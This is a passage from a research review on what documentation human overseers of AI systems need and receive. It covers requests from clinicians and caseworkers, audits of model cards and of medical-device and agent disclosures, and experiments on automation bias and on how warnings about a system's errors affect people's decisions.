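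The Dutch participants wanted a summary inside the software, with more detail available on demand, but they disagreed about warnings. AI experts suggested blocking predictions for patients outside the model's scope. Some clinicians thought doctors should decide this themselves, and one pointed out that some 72-year-olds function better than their age suggests. Clinicians also thought their colleagues might ignore pop-ups and would probably not read disclaimers.

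Mingels and colleagues don't include updates in their list of themes, but the mistakes in Allegheny County suggest that staff need to be told when a model changes. In 2018 the county added allegation types to the model and removed welfare records. When Kawakami and colleagues visited years later, some workers thought that allegations had little effect and that welfare records still raised the score. These workers may have learned how an earlier version worked or guessed wrong, but a two-line notice could have corrected them either way. The Model Facts label has a version number, and a hospital that adopts a model needs a new label with results for its own patients.

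### Requests compared with Article 13

The minimum information required by Article 13(3) of the AI Act covers only some of these requests. Allegheny County is outside the EU, but its workers' questions could come up in any benefits office or child welfare agency.

| What people asked for | Who asked | Closest item in Article 13(3) |
|---|---|---|
| How the system's errors compare with their own | Pathologists | The system's accuracy, with no human comparison |
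| How strict the system is and who labelled its training data | Pathologists | No separate item; could go under training data or interpretation |
| Which patients the training data included and excluded | Dutch clinicians | Relevant information on training data, when appropriate |
| Which factors or people raised a score | Hotline staff | What the system can do to explain its output, where applicable |
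| Which information the system uses and lacks | Pathologists and hotline staff | Specifications for the input data, when appropriate |
| A useful reply to a question | Hotline staff | The provider's contact details, with no duty to reply |

The missing comparison with human performance is probably the most serious gap. A provider can measure a system's accuracy against expert labels without testing how well ordinary doctors grade the same images. A doctor using the system would then know, for example, that it is right 85% of the time, but not whether she does better or worse than it does on the cases she finds difficult.

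Article 13 also requires information that the clinicians did not request. Mingels and colleagues' themes do not include cybersecurity, hardware, logs or the system's expected lifetime, presumably because these matter more to the IT department. More surprisingly, they don't include how to override or stop the system. Doctors may assume that the decision is theirs. But people also can't ask about an option they don't know exists, so the provider has to describe it without being asked.

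### Why writers leave questions unanswered

Organisations seldom prioritise documentation unless a regulation requires it or a client asks for it, according to Winecoff and Bogen. Developers often believe that it counts for less in their evaluations and promotions than product work. The people who write the documentation are often not the ones who benefit from it, so a developer who spends two days describing a limitation may only save time for someone else.

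Developers also want to automate documentation because they lack time. Software can copy test results into a document, but it can't easily record why the team made a choice. Someone has to write the reasons by hand, and they become outdated if no one revises them when the system changes. Documentation is also worse when it doesn't fit into the writers' normal work. Practitioners who had to use a separate tool made more errors and noted fewer ethical concerns than those who could write in their usual tools.

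Some writers are reluctant to document limitations for better reasons. They feel unqualified to speculate about harms in uses they know little about, or worry that a list of concerns will give readers a false sense of security. The AI experts in the Dutch study said developers without a clinical background find it hard to judge which limitations matter, and proposed writing the limitations section with people from other disciplines.

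The evidence on writers is fairly limited. Only eight of the 37 proposed forms of documentation came with empirical findings about their use, and seven of the 51 publications in the review studied practitioners at work.

Pathologists wanted to know how the Google team's model coped with difficult material such as crushed tissue, but the team couldn't tell them because it had labelled its images only by cancer grade. More detailed labelling would have taken up specialists' time, so the team didn't do it just to answer this question. It added the labels later, when the model had almost stopped improving and they might help fix its errors. Different engineers also knew about different oddities, such as the model marking half of a single gland as cancerous, and no one had a complete list.

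Better questions can help with some of this. When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another team to describe a model's inputs, the engineer replied "images and metadata". When they instead asked which inputs the model lacked that a doctor would normally consider, the engineer explained that the training had not covered how a disease progresses over time, which is far more useful for a doctor to know.

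The AI Act should give providers a stronger incentive to write documentation, since regulation is one of the few things that make organisations take it seriously. But Winecoff and Bogen warn that people motivated mainly by compliance may overlook problems that existing policies do not cover. For example, a provider could complete every item in Article 13(3) without comparing the system with its users.

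### Whether people would use the answers

People may ask for information that they would never read. Many of the Dutch clinicians said that they or their colleagues wouldn't have time to read up on a model. The study probably understates this problem, because 18 of the 26 invited clinicians did not take part, eight of them for lack of time. Those who took part all worked in academic or specialist hospitals and had already encountered AI. Only one had used AI solely in the form of chatbots, so the requests mostly concern prediction and imaging tools. With a general language model, a doctor can't compare her patient with the training population in the same way.

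Readers may also misunderstand the documentation they asked for. Winecoff and Bogen cite a study in which a significant share of non-technical practitioners could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. People's impressions of a tool are also not a reliable measure of its influence on them. *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, introduces a report on discrepancies between the perceived and actual effects of such tools.

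Researchers can get more realistic requests by letting people try the work first. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants checked marks given by an automated grading system, then worked out in groups what an overseer would need. Participants who have done the task are more likely to ask for something they lacked during it, but their requests don't show that having it would have improved their checking.

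The Google team collected some data on how pathologists performed after reading its training materials. Twenty pathologists graded biopsies with and without the AI over eight weeks and received a short summary of the materials each week. Of the 17 who completed the final survey, nine mentioned the advice about grade groups 1 and 2. With the AI, those nine were right 78% of the time, compared with 72% for the other eight. Without the AI, the two groups did about equally well, at 71% and 69%.

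Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the study and caution that it can't establish whether the advice worked. Pathologists who paid closer attention to the AI may have been more likely both to remember the advice and to use the system well. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the advice to a randomly chosen half of the pathologists and compare the two halves' results.

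## What published documentation contains

Several research teams have measured how much of the information overseers need is in published documents. They collect the documents, compile a checklist from existing guidelines, and mark each item as present or absent.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) examines model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu, Callahan et al., 2022) examines the "model briefs" that Epic, a US supplier of health record software, writes for users of its prediction models. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro et al., 2024) examines what information is publicly available about radiology products with a CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the EU.

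Two recurring surveys cover general-purpose AI. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies that develop foundation models, also called general-purpose models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement.

| Audit | Documents | Checklist | Who scored | Main result |
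|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 model cards, October 2022 | Seven standard sections | Software that searched for keywords | 17.4% of cards had a limitations section |
| Lu and colleagues | 12 Epic model briefs, March 2021 | 220 items from 15 guidelines | Four reviewers and an adjudicator | The median brief had 39% of the items that applied to it |
| Fehr and colleagues | Public information on 14 products, January 2023 | 55 questions | One co-author | The median product got 29.1% of the points |
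| Wan and colleagues | Disclosures by 13 companies, 2025 | 100 indicators | The research team | Companies averaged 41 points out of 100 |
| Staufer and colleagues | Public information on 30 agents, end of 2025 | 45 fields | Seven co-authors, with a second person checking each entry | 227 of 1,350 entries had no information |

These results can't be compared with one another because each depends on the checklist used. When Lu and colleagues scored their 12 briefs against each of the 15 guidelines separately, the briefs contained on average 74% of the applicable items from the Model Facts label, but only 18% of those from the ML Test Score, a checklist for engineers who put models into operation. None of the five audits was designed to cover tools that public agencies use to decide on benefits, so the caseworker's documents could be better or worse than the ones audited.

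### Three faults in a document

A document can fail to help an overseer because an item is missing, too vague to act on, wrong, or out of date. The instructions for the caseworker's fraud tool might not mention self-employed claimants, or might state only that "performance may vary between groups". Or they might give the share of correct flags as 30% when fraud has become rarer and the true figure is now 14%.

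A checklist works well for finding missing items, but it reveals vague ones only if the scorer also judges whether each answer is good enough. It can't reveal a wrong figure, because the scorer compares the document with a list of questions, not with the system.

### Model cards without limitations

In October 2022, Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models, and about 43% of them had a model card. Only 17.4% of the cards had a limitations section, so about one model in 13 had a card with that section. Meanwhile, 74.3% of the cards described the model's training. The share of cards with a limitations section was falling over time.

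Widely used models had better documentation. Models with a card accounted for 90.5% of downloads, and 39 of the top 100 cards had a limitations section. The keyword search may also have missed limitations described elsewhere on the card, such as in the section on uses, but only 8.1% of completed uses sections warned against misuse or unsuitable uses.

More recent figures are similar. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covers about 97,900 models. An AI bill of materials is a structured list of an AI system's components. The field for technical limitations was filled in for 16.7% of the models, and the field for safety risk assessment for 9.8%. These are percentages of models, not model cards, so they don't show whether documentation has improved since 2022.

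The same measurement found no entry under "intended use" for any of the models. This result is doubtful, because Liang and colleagues found many cards that clearly described their model's task. Developers had probably written the information in a form that the field did not capture. The figure for limitations could be too low for the same reason.

Liang and colleagues also had a Hugging Face employee with a background in AI research write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. Each card took 40 minutes on average, so the time it takes to write a card doesn't fully explain why so many are missing. But an outsider can only write up what someone already knows about a model, and 40 minutes is not enough to test it on a new group of people.

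### Documents for medical products

Epic's model briefs were good at explaining what each model was for. All 12 described how clinicians should use the model and who the users would be. They contained much less about errors:

- Four briefs reported performance for separate groups of patients.
- Four described a test on data from outside the development setting.
- Five gave the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases it catches.
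- One gave its specificity, the share of people without the condition whom it correctly leaves unflagged.
- At most one warned users when to stop using the model.

At most one brief gave both of the rates a hospital needs to calculate the positive predictive value for its own patients. Eight briefs gave a positive predictive value, but these values may not hold where the condition is rarer or more common.

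The European radiology products' scores varied more widely, from 6.4% to 60.9% of the available points. Seven of the 14 products had some published caveats about where or on whom to use them. Only one vendor discussed the harm a wrong prediction could do, and it considered that harm negligible. No vendor explained how it monitors its products for bias.

Most of the information came from scientific articles. Products with at least one open-access article scored 22.7% or more, while those without any scored 11.8% or less. A radiologist is unlikely to look up an article during a shift, so even a high score doesn't mean she has the information while she works. Fehr and colleagues spent at most ten minutes on each vendor's website and may have missed something, but they point out that few other readers would search for hours.

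These vendors may not have broken any rule. As *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* explains, EU law requires a public summary of safety and performance only for implantable devices and those in Class III, the highest risk class. The 14 products were in Class IIb, one class lower.

In the United States, the FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorises. In 2025, researchers scored the summaries of 1,012 AI devices on 17 characteristics, and the average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half reported no measure of performance. Scores rose by only 0.88 points after the FDA and its partners issued principles for good practice in 2021.

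Some of those devices date from long before these principles, but newer summaries have similar gaps. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity, and 15.5% of the summaries reported patients' race or ethnicity. Safety risks are reported even less often, for 6.1% of the devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers clearances from 1995 to July 2023.

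### General-purpose models and agents

The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Changes in method may explain part of the fall. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and gathered the information themselves for six companies, whereas in 2024 every company submitted its own report. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

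The new edition is also less informative about limitations. Earlier editions had a separate group of indicators for limitations, which the 2025 edition merges with those for risks and trustworthiness. A company could now earn points for publishing tests of whether its model helps criminals, even if it doesn't reveal how often the model leaves something out of a summary, which would interest the caseworker more.

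Most companies publish test results, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions may score well on them and still fail on new ones, so readers can't tell from a published accuracy figure how accurate the model would be in their own work.

Developers of agents publish even less about safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, or 56%, compared with 17% of all entries. Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself. Tests of the underlying model don't replace this evaluation, because they may cover what the model writes but not what happens when an agent can also send emails and make payments.

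The Agent Index also has fields for emergency stops, actions that need a user's approval, and monitoring. Its annotators used public documents and, where they could, demonstrations, but did not test how the agents behave. An entry can therefore record that an agent has a stop button, but not whether pressing it halts a payment already in progress. The completed entries average 14 words, too few to cover who may stop the agent, how quickly it stops and what it leaves unfinished.

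### Warnings too vague to act on

Of the 14 products Fehr and colleagues studied, only SenseCare Chest DR Pro, which looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, had a critical warning in the EU's device database. According to the warning, the product "is only used for assisted diagnosis, cannot be used alone for diagnosis", and a qualified professional should make the final diagnosis.

An auditor could reasonably record that the documentation contains a warning. But the warning gives a radiologist no reason to do anything differently, because she is already a qualified professional making the final diagnosis. It doesn't tell her which X-rays the product reads badly, or whether the product tends to miss abnormalities or report ones that aren't there.

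Other vendors' caveats were more useful. The documentation for CAD4TB, which looks for signs of tuberculosis, excludes children aged four and under, and a clinician can easily check a patient's age. According to the material on Transpara, a breast cancer product, Western patients were overrepresented in its training data, which may explain its weaker results in an Asian setting. A radiologist in Seoul who read this would know to give the product's output less weight, but not whether it tends to miss cancers or flag too many.

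General disclaimers, such as "not intended for production", are common on model cards too. Among the top 100 cards on Hugging Face, 89% of the limitations sections included one. A section can contain both a disclaimer and a specific limitation, but *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 Hugging Face cards and found that they often mentioned limitations and rarely described them in detail.

Longer documents won't necessarily help. Limitations sections were already the longest sections on the top 1,000 cards that had them, averaging 151 words. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries* (2026), Lui and Wang hypothesize that the FDA's summaries can contain a lot of technical detail but little that helps readers assess fairness. They say this hypothesis still needs testing.

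Auditors who try to score vagueness often disagree about it. Fehr and colleagues gave half a point for partial information, and a single person decided what counted as partial. Lu and colleagues' reviewers agreed on 76% of their assessments. They found it hard to agree on some items, including whether a brief discussed its limitations and caveats, because each reviewer had to decide how much discussion was enough.

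They also had instructions to give the vendor the benefit of the doubt. For an item on how the model was tested in a new setting before deployment, they gave credit to a brief that told users to contact a support representative. The median of 39% is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a neutral estimate.

A stricter checklist could require each limitation to describe something the overseer can recognise in a single case and to include an action to take. The exclusion of young children would pass, but the warning about assisted diagnosis would fail. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether a limitation meets these requirements more often than on whether a discussion is "sufficient".

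### Figures that are wrong or out of date

The reviewers credited all 12 of Epic's briefs with stating the model's area under the curve (AUC), but they could not tell from the briefs whether the figures would hold in other hospitals, because that takes data on new patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of the sepsis model and found an AUC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

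An auditor who can't test the system can at least look for signs that a document is out of date. Only five of the 11 briefs that should have named the model version did so. Fehr and colleagues couldn't establish whether the information they found applied to the current version of each product. Without a version number and a date, a hospital that has just installed an update can't tell whether the published figures still apply.

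Published documents about the same product can also contradict each other. *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence* compared the marketing of AI devices with their FDA summaries and found significant discrepancies. An audit that combines several sources, as Fehr and colleagues' did, may give a product credit for a statement on its website even if another document contradicts it. Scoring each document separately would take longer but would reveal such conflicts.

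### What developers say in reply

Developers often justify thin documentation by the need to protect trade secrets. Fehr and colleagues report that vendors may refuse to share training data, or even a summary of it, for this reason. The argument is plausible for training data and model weights, which a competitor could copy, but much weaker for limitations. A competitor learns little of commercial value from a warning that a product doesn't work for small children.

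Epic's response to the audit also counts against the argument. After Lu and colleagues released a preprint, they discussed it with the company's data science team. Epic then added confidence intervals, its method for filling in missing data, and more detail about its algorithms to its briefs. Epic evidently didn't need to keep this information secret. IBM scored 95 points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so a commercial developer can disclose a great deal, although a company that sells mainly to other businesses may gain more from openness than one that sells to consumers.

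The audits can't show how often developers withhold information on purpose. *Piloting a Survey-Based Assessment of Transparency and Trustworthiness*, which tested an earlier version of Fehr and colleagues' questionnaire, scored "not able to disclose" as zero, the same as a missing answer or "don't know". A vendor that had tested its product on older patients but kept the result secret would get the same score as one that had never run the test. The difference matters to an overseer because her employer could ask the first vendor for the result.

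Security is a better reason for keeping some limitations off the public internet. If the city published that its fraud score doesn't measure whether payslips are forged, forgers would benefit. The caseworker still needs to know this, so the provider should put it in the instructions and leave it out of the brochure. Allegheny County did roughly the opposite with its child welfare tool, publishing the documentation online while giving its own staff very little. Security also doesn't explain most of the gaps in the medical documents, since knowing that a model is less accurate for women doesn't help anyone attack a hospital.

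The most serious objection to relying on published documents is that customers may receive fuller ones in private. Fehr and colleagues accept that their scores don't show how open vendors are with customers or authorities. Websites for AI devices often require potential buyers to request a demonstration to see more. *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices* notes that readers of the FDA's summaries may mistake a lack of public information for a lack of testing. The Agent Index may also miss documents shared privately, since 13 of its 30 agents are products for businesses.

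Lu and colleagues read documents that Epic wrote for the people using its models, which makes their study the best available test of this reply. Those documents still lacked most of the items on the list. The study covers only one vendor in 2021, and Epic may have told hospitals more in meetings or on the phone. But the findings are a reason not to assume that a private document fills the gaps in a public one.

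Staufer and colleagues also sent each company its entries and gave it four weeks to correct them. Companies responded in some form for 23% of the 30 agents and gave substantive comments on only four. Those that didn't respond may still have had something to add, since a busy company may ignore a request from academics. It would find a customer's request harder to ignore, so before signing the contract, the city could ask the software firm for all the documentation it gives customers and check whether any of it mentions the self-employed.

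## Experiments on telling people about a system's errors

To find out whether information about a system's errors improves decisions, researchers have to give it to a randomly chosen group and compare that group with people who didn't get it. Model cards were introduced without such a test. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no conclusive experiment had yet shown whether, or for whom, information about a model and its performance is useful.

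Later experiments are easy to misread because users' overall accuracy can rise even when they catch fewer of the system's errors, and an overseer's main concern is catching those errors. Suppose an AI system is right in 75 of 100 cases, and a user follows it in 80% of cases, chosen at random. She accepts 60 right outputs and rejects 5 wrong ones, so she handles 65 cases correctly. If something persuades her to follow it in 90% of cases, again at random, she handles 70 correctly but rejects only two or three of the 25 wrong outputs.

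### How much wrong advice affects professionals

Wrong advice can sharply reduce the accuracy of experienced professionals. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

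| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists resisted them best but still rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, those with more training also had much lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The residents read text descriptions of the images, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate.

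Language models can mislead doctors who have been trained to check their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

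That score averages all six cases. If the planted errors did no harm in the three cases with correct advice, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it, but the errors clearly still had a large effect. The course covered language models in general, so the doctors had no particular reason to doubt the three wrong recommendations.

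*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals became significantly less accurate than their baseline when they saw incorrect AI recommendations. The review also reports that people defer to an output more readily when it is hard to check.

Automation bias explains only some of the errors people make with AI help. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on MRI scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of their AI-assisted errors. The effect also occurs without AI. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports a flight simulator experiment with 80 students, in which those flying with an automated aid responded far less reliably than those with only the instruments.

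### A single accuracy figure

The simplest thing to tell people is how often the system is right. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes an experiment in which crowd workers predicted whether people at speed dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, participants made a prediction, saw the model's, and could then change their own. Halfway through, a screen showed them how accurate they and the model had been so far.

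| Experiment | Participants | Accuracy stated at the start | Accuracy reported halfway | Effect of the stated figure after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,994 | None, 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% | 80% | Smaller, but still significant |
| 2 | 757 | 60% or 90% | 55% or 100% | Significant only at 100% |
| 3 | 1,042 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Substantial at all three levels |

In the first experiment, everyone saw the same predictions for the same dates, but people followed the model more often if they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate. Before the halfway screen, the stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's prediction after disagreeing with it, compared with about 1.4% afterwards. Some participants earned ten cents for each correct prediction, but this made no significant difference. Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes,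 such as those a doctor faces, might have an effect.

The accuracy people observed also affected their trust, whatever figure they had read at the start. An exploratory analysis suggests that participants compared the model's results with their own and trusted it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. A caseworker could make this comparison only if her office investigated enough claims to tell her how accurate she and the model had each been.

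In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) followed up this work by also showing people how confident the model was in each prediction. People's decisions to follow the model were generally influenced more by its stated and observed accuracy than by its confidence, especially once they had seen how it performed.

Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model but did not measure how often they rejected its wrong predictions. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every prediction, so it can hardly help anyone find the wrong ones. In signal detection terms, it changes how readily people override an output without making them better at detecting errors. A provider that prints "95% accurate" in large type should therefore expect overseers to accept more outputs, both correct and incorrect.

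A reliability figure for each case might work better than an overall one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for a trial of this idea with ChatGPT-5.1. According to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, one group of doctors sees the model's baseline accuracy and a colour-coded confidence signal for each case, and the other group sees neither. The trial can test the combined effect of the two, but it can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the accuracy figure.

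### Where the system fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, came closest to testing a documented failure mode. They assigned 225 crowd workers to one of three tasks and, within each task, to one of three conditions. Some worked without AI. Others saw an AI's answers and read that it was 90% accurate. The rest saw the same information, plus a short notice whenever a case belonged to a group on which the AI did badly, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

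Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers wrote the AI's answers in advance so that it got 19 of 20 ordinary cases right, two of five in one weak group and one of five in the other. Its actual accuracy was therefore 73%, not the 90% the researchers had stated.

| Task | Weak groups | Overall accuracy with AI and notices, compared with no AI | Effect of the notices on weak groups |
|---|---|---|---|
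| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words; reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 6 to 22 points higher | None detected |
| Classifying satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | None detected |
| Naming birds | Two species of wren; two species of woodpecker | 0 to 16 points higher | Better on woodpeckers, none detected on wrens |

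The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. They compare people who had both the AI and the notices with people who had neither, so part of the gain may come from the AI. Among people who used the AI, the notices made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy in any task. With about 25 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

The woodpecker results are the best evidence that a notice can work. People who saw the AI's answers without a notice did worse on the woodpeckers than people working alone, so the AI had misled them. People who saw the notice did significantly better than those without it, because they could tell the two woodpeckers apart once they had a reason to look.

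The fake-review task suggests that readers also need to know what to do when an AI is likely to be wrong. Participants almost certainly recognised the doubtful cases, since anyone can count exclamation marks, but people are poor at spotting fake reviews and had little to replace the AI's answer with. They could have used the accuracy figures in the notices. The only two answers were "truthful" and "deceptive", so when an AI is right one time in five, the opposite answer is right four times in five. Reversing the AI's answers in both weak groups and following them elsewhere would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, instead of the AI's 22. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notices were not actionable enough. A sentence such as "for these reviews, the opposite answer is usually right" might have helped more than the percentage did.

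In the satellite task there was little left to improve, because people working alone were already right about 90% of the time.

Cabrera and colleagues also think the notices made people rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, where it was nearly always right. That would be useful, but they report no significant difference on those cases between AI users with and without notices. Greater reliance could also be dangerous outside the laboratory, because a provider knows only the weaknesses it has found, whereas the experimenters knew they had listed every weak group.

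The notices had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. A provider that tested its instructions with a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement on woodpeckers.

### Worked examples

A trainer can have people work through examples instead of telling them where a system fails. Mozannar and colleagues (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, recruited 150 crowd workers to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. The workers could answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so a worker who learned which were which would know exactly when to use it.

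Before the test, one group of 50 worked through nine examples. For each one, participants answered the question, learned whether they and the AI were right, looked at two similar examples and wrote down a rule, such as that the AI is bad at questions about soccer. They could consult their rules during the test. Only half worked out the right lessons. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians.

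The examples did not improve results overall. On a measure of how closely answers match the correct ones, the group taught with them scored 58.2 and the untaught group scored 57.6. Taught participants did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on those they left to the AI (50.7 against 57.8), because they more often used the AI's answer when it was wrong. This may be partly because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, which made bad answers easier to avoid.

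Participants who had written accurate rules scored 62.8, and the rest of the taught group scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused the higher scores, since more attentive people may have been better at both the rules and the questions. Still, the result suggests that examples are a risky substitute for a plain statement, because half the readers may draw the wrong conclusion from them.

A later experiment, in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), combined examples with written descriptions. Crowd workers judged whether blurred road images contained a traffic light. Every participant who used the AI first read a card, much like a model card, that listed the overall accuracy of the AI and of people, and the AI's accuracy on six kinds of image. One group of 50 also took ten short lessons. In each lesson, participants judged an image, learned whether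 they and the AI were right, and then read a description of that kind of image with advice on whether to rely on the AI.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% |
| People alone | 78.5% |
| People with the AI and the card | 77.2% |
| The same, plus on-screen advice on when to use the AI | 81.4% |
| The same, plus examples without descriptions | 80.4% |
| The same, plus lessons with descriptions | 82.6% |
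| The same, plus lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% |

Only the lessons with descriptions and without the on-screen advice were significantly better than the card by itself, by 5.4 percentage points. Participants who took these lessons also relied on the AI more often and spent less time on each image.

People who had only the card did no better with the AI than without it. Nobody used the AI without the card, so the experiment can't show what the card contributed, but its contents suggest why it may not have helped much. It gave the AI's accuracy as 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 86% for images with none. To know which figure applied, a participant had to count the lights, and then she would already have had her answer. The same figures imply that the AI often overlooks a traffic light when there are only a few, so its "no" answers are worth checking. If the entry described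 the failure this way, people could act on it.

The lessons did not help with multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5, an older language model. People who took them were right 74.4% of the time, compared with 75.0% for those who didn't. The model answered 72.9% of these questions correctly, compared with 52.8% for people working alone, so participants who doubted its answer often had no better one. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote in its explanations that the answer was unclear, which may already have warned people.

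### Failures experienced during training

Overseers may take a failure more seriously after experiencing it themselves. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid alerted them to faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half the students also experienced two faults that the aid failed to report.

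In the main session, the aid reported nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Among the students who had only read the warning, 80% overlooked the fault until the system was in an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced missed faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, all the students had already seen it miss one, and the two groups were about equal, at 22% and 18%.

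For the final fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, which neither group had met before. Overall, 74% of the students followed it, and the training made no difference. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault checked the instruments more often while no alarm was showing, but they didn't check its diagnoses any more carefully. In an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, which Bahner and colleagues describe, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but were no more watchful while no alarm was showing.

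Training on one failure mode therefore seems to protect people mainly against that failure mode. A hospital that shows radiologists ten tumours a system missed shouldn't assume that they will also question its false alarms. Each group had only about a dozen students, so the percentages are rough. However, the two experiments support each other, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experiences with it did.

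Checking was not always enough either. About a fifth of the students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong.

Seeing errors can also make people use a system less in general. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people make diagrams with generative AI that had an error rate of 10%, 30% or 50%. People who saw more errors used the AI less. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although failure at an easy task might seem more alarming.

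### Reasons and explanations

People generally find it reassuring when a system gives reasons for an output, or when its documentation explains why the system sometimes fails. This reassurance is a problem when the output is wrong.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people received AI advice based on more than one type of data. The advice was right in 75% of cases. Appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, was 61.8% when people saw only the overall advice, 63.9% with explanations added, and 66.9% when they also saw separate advice for each type of data. The share rose because people followed the AI more often, and they did not get better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. Someone who followed all of the advice would have scored 75%, higher than participants did in any condition.

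Explanations from language models have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) began with 16 people who answered factual questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT was wrong, their final answer agreed with it in nine cases and disagreed in four. In the larger controlled experiment that followed, explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, according to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026). People relied less on incorrect answers when the response cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

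Contradictions and sources give the reader something to check. In one of the think-aloud sessions, ChatGPT said that Tesla's first car came out in 2008 and later changed the year to 2006. A user can see that one of the dates must be wrong without knowing anything about cars, whereas a fluent and consistent explanation of a wrong answer gives no such hint.

Explanations can help experts who can follow the reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a trade summary of an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026), reports that radiologists performed best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. Lists of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. A radiologist can check each step against the image, but a list of diagnoses gives her fewer claims to test. This is an important exception, but the experiment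 used written-up cases in a controlled setting.

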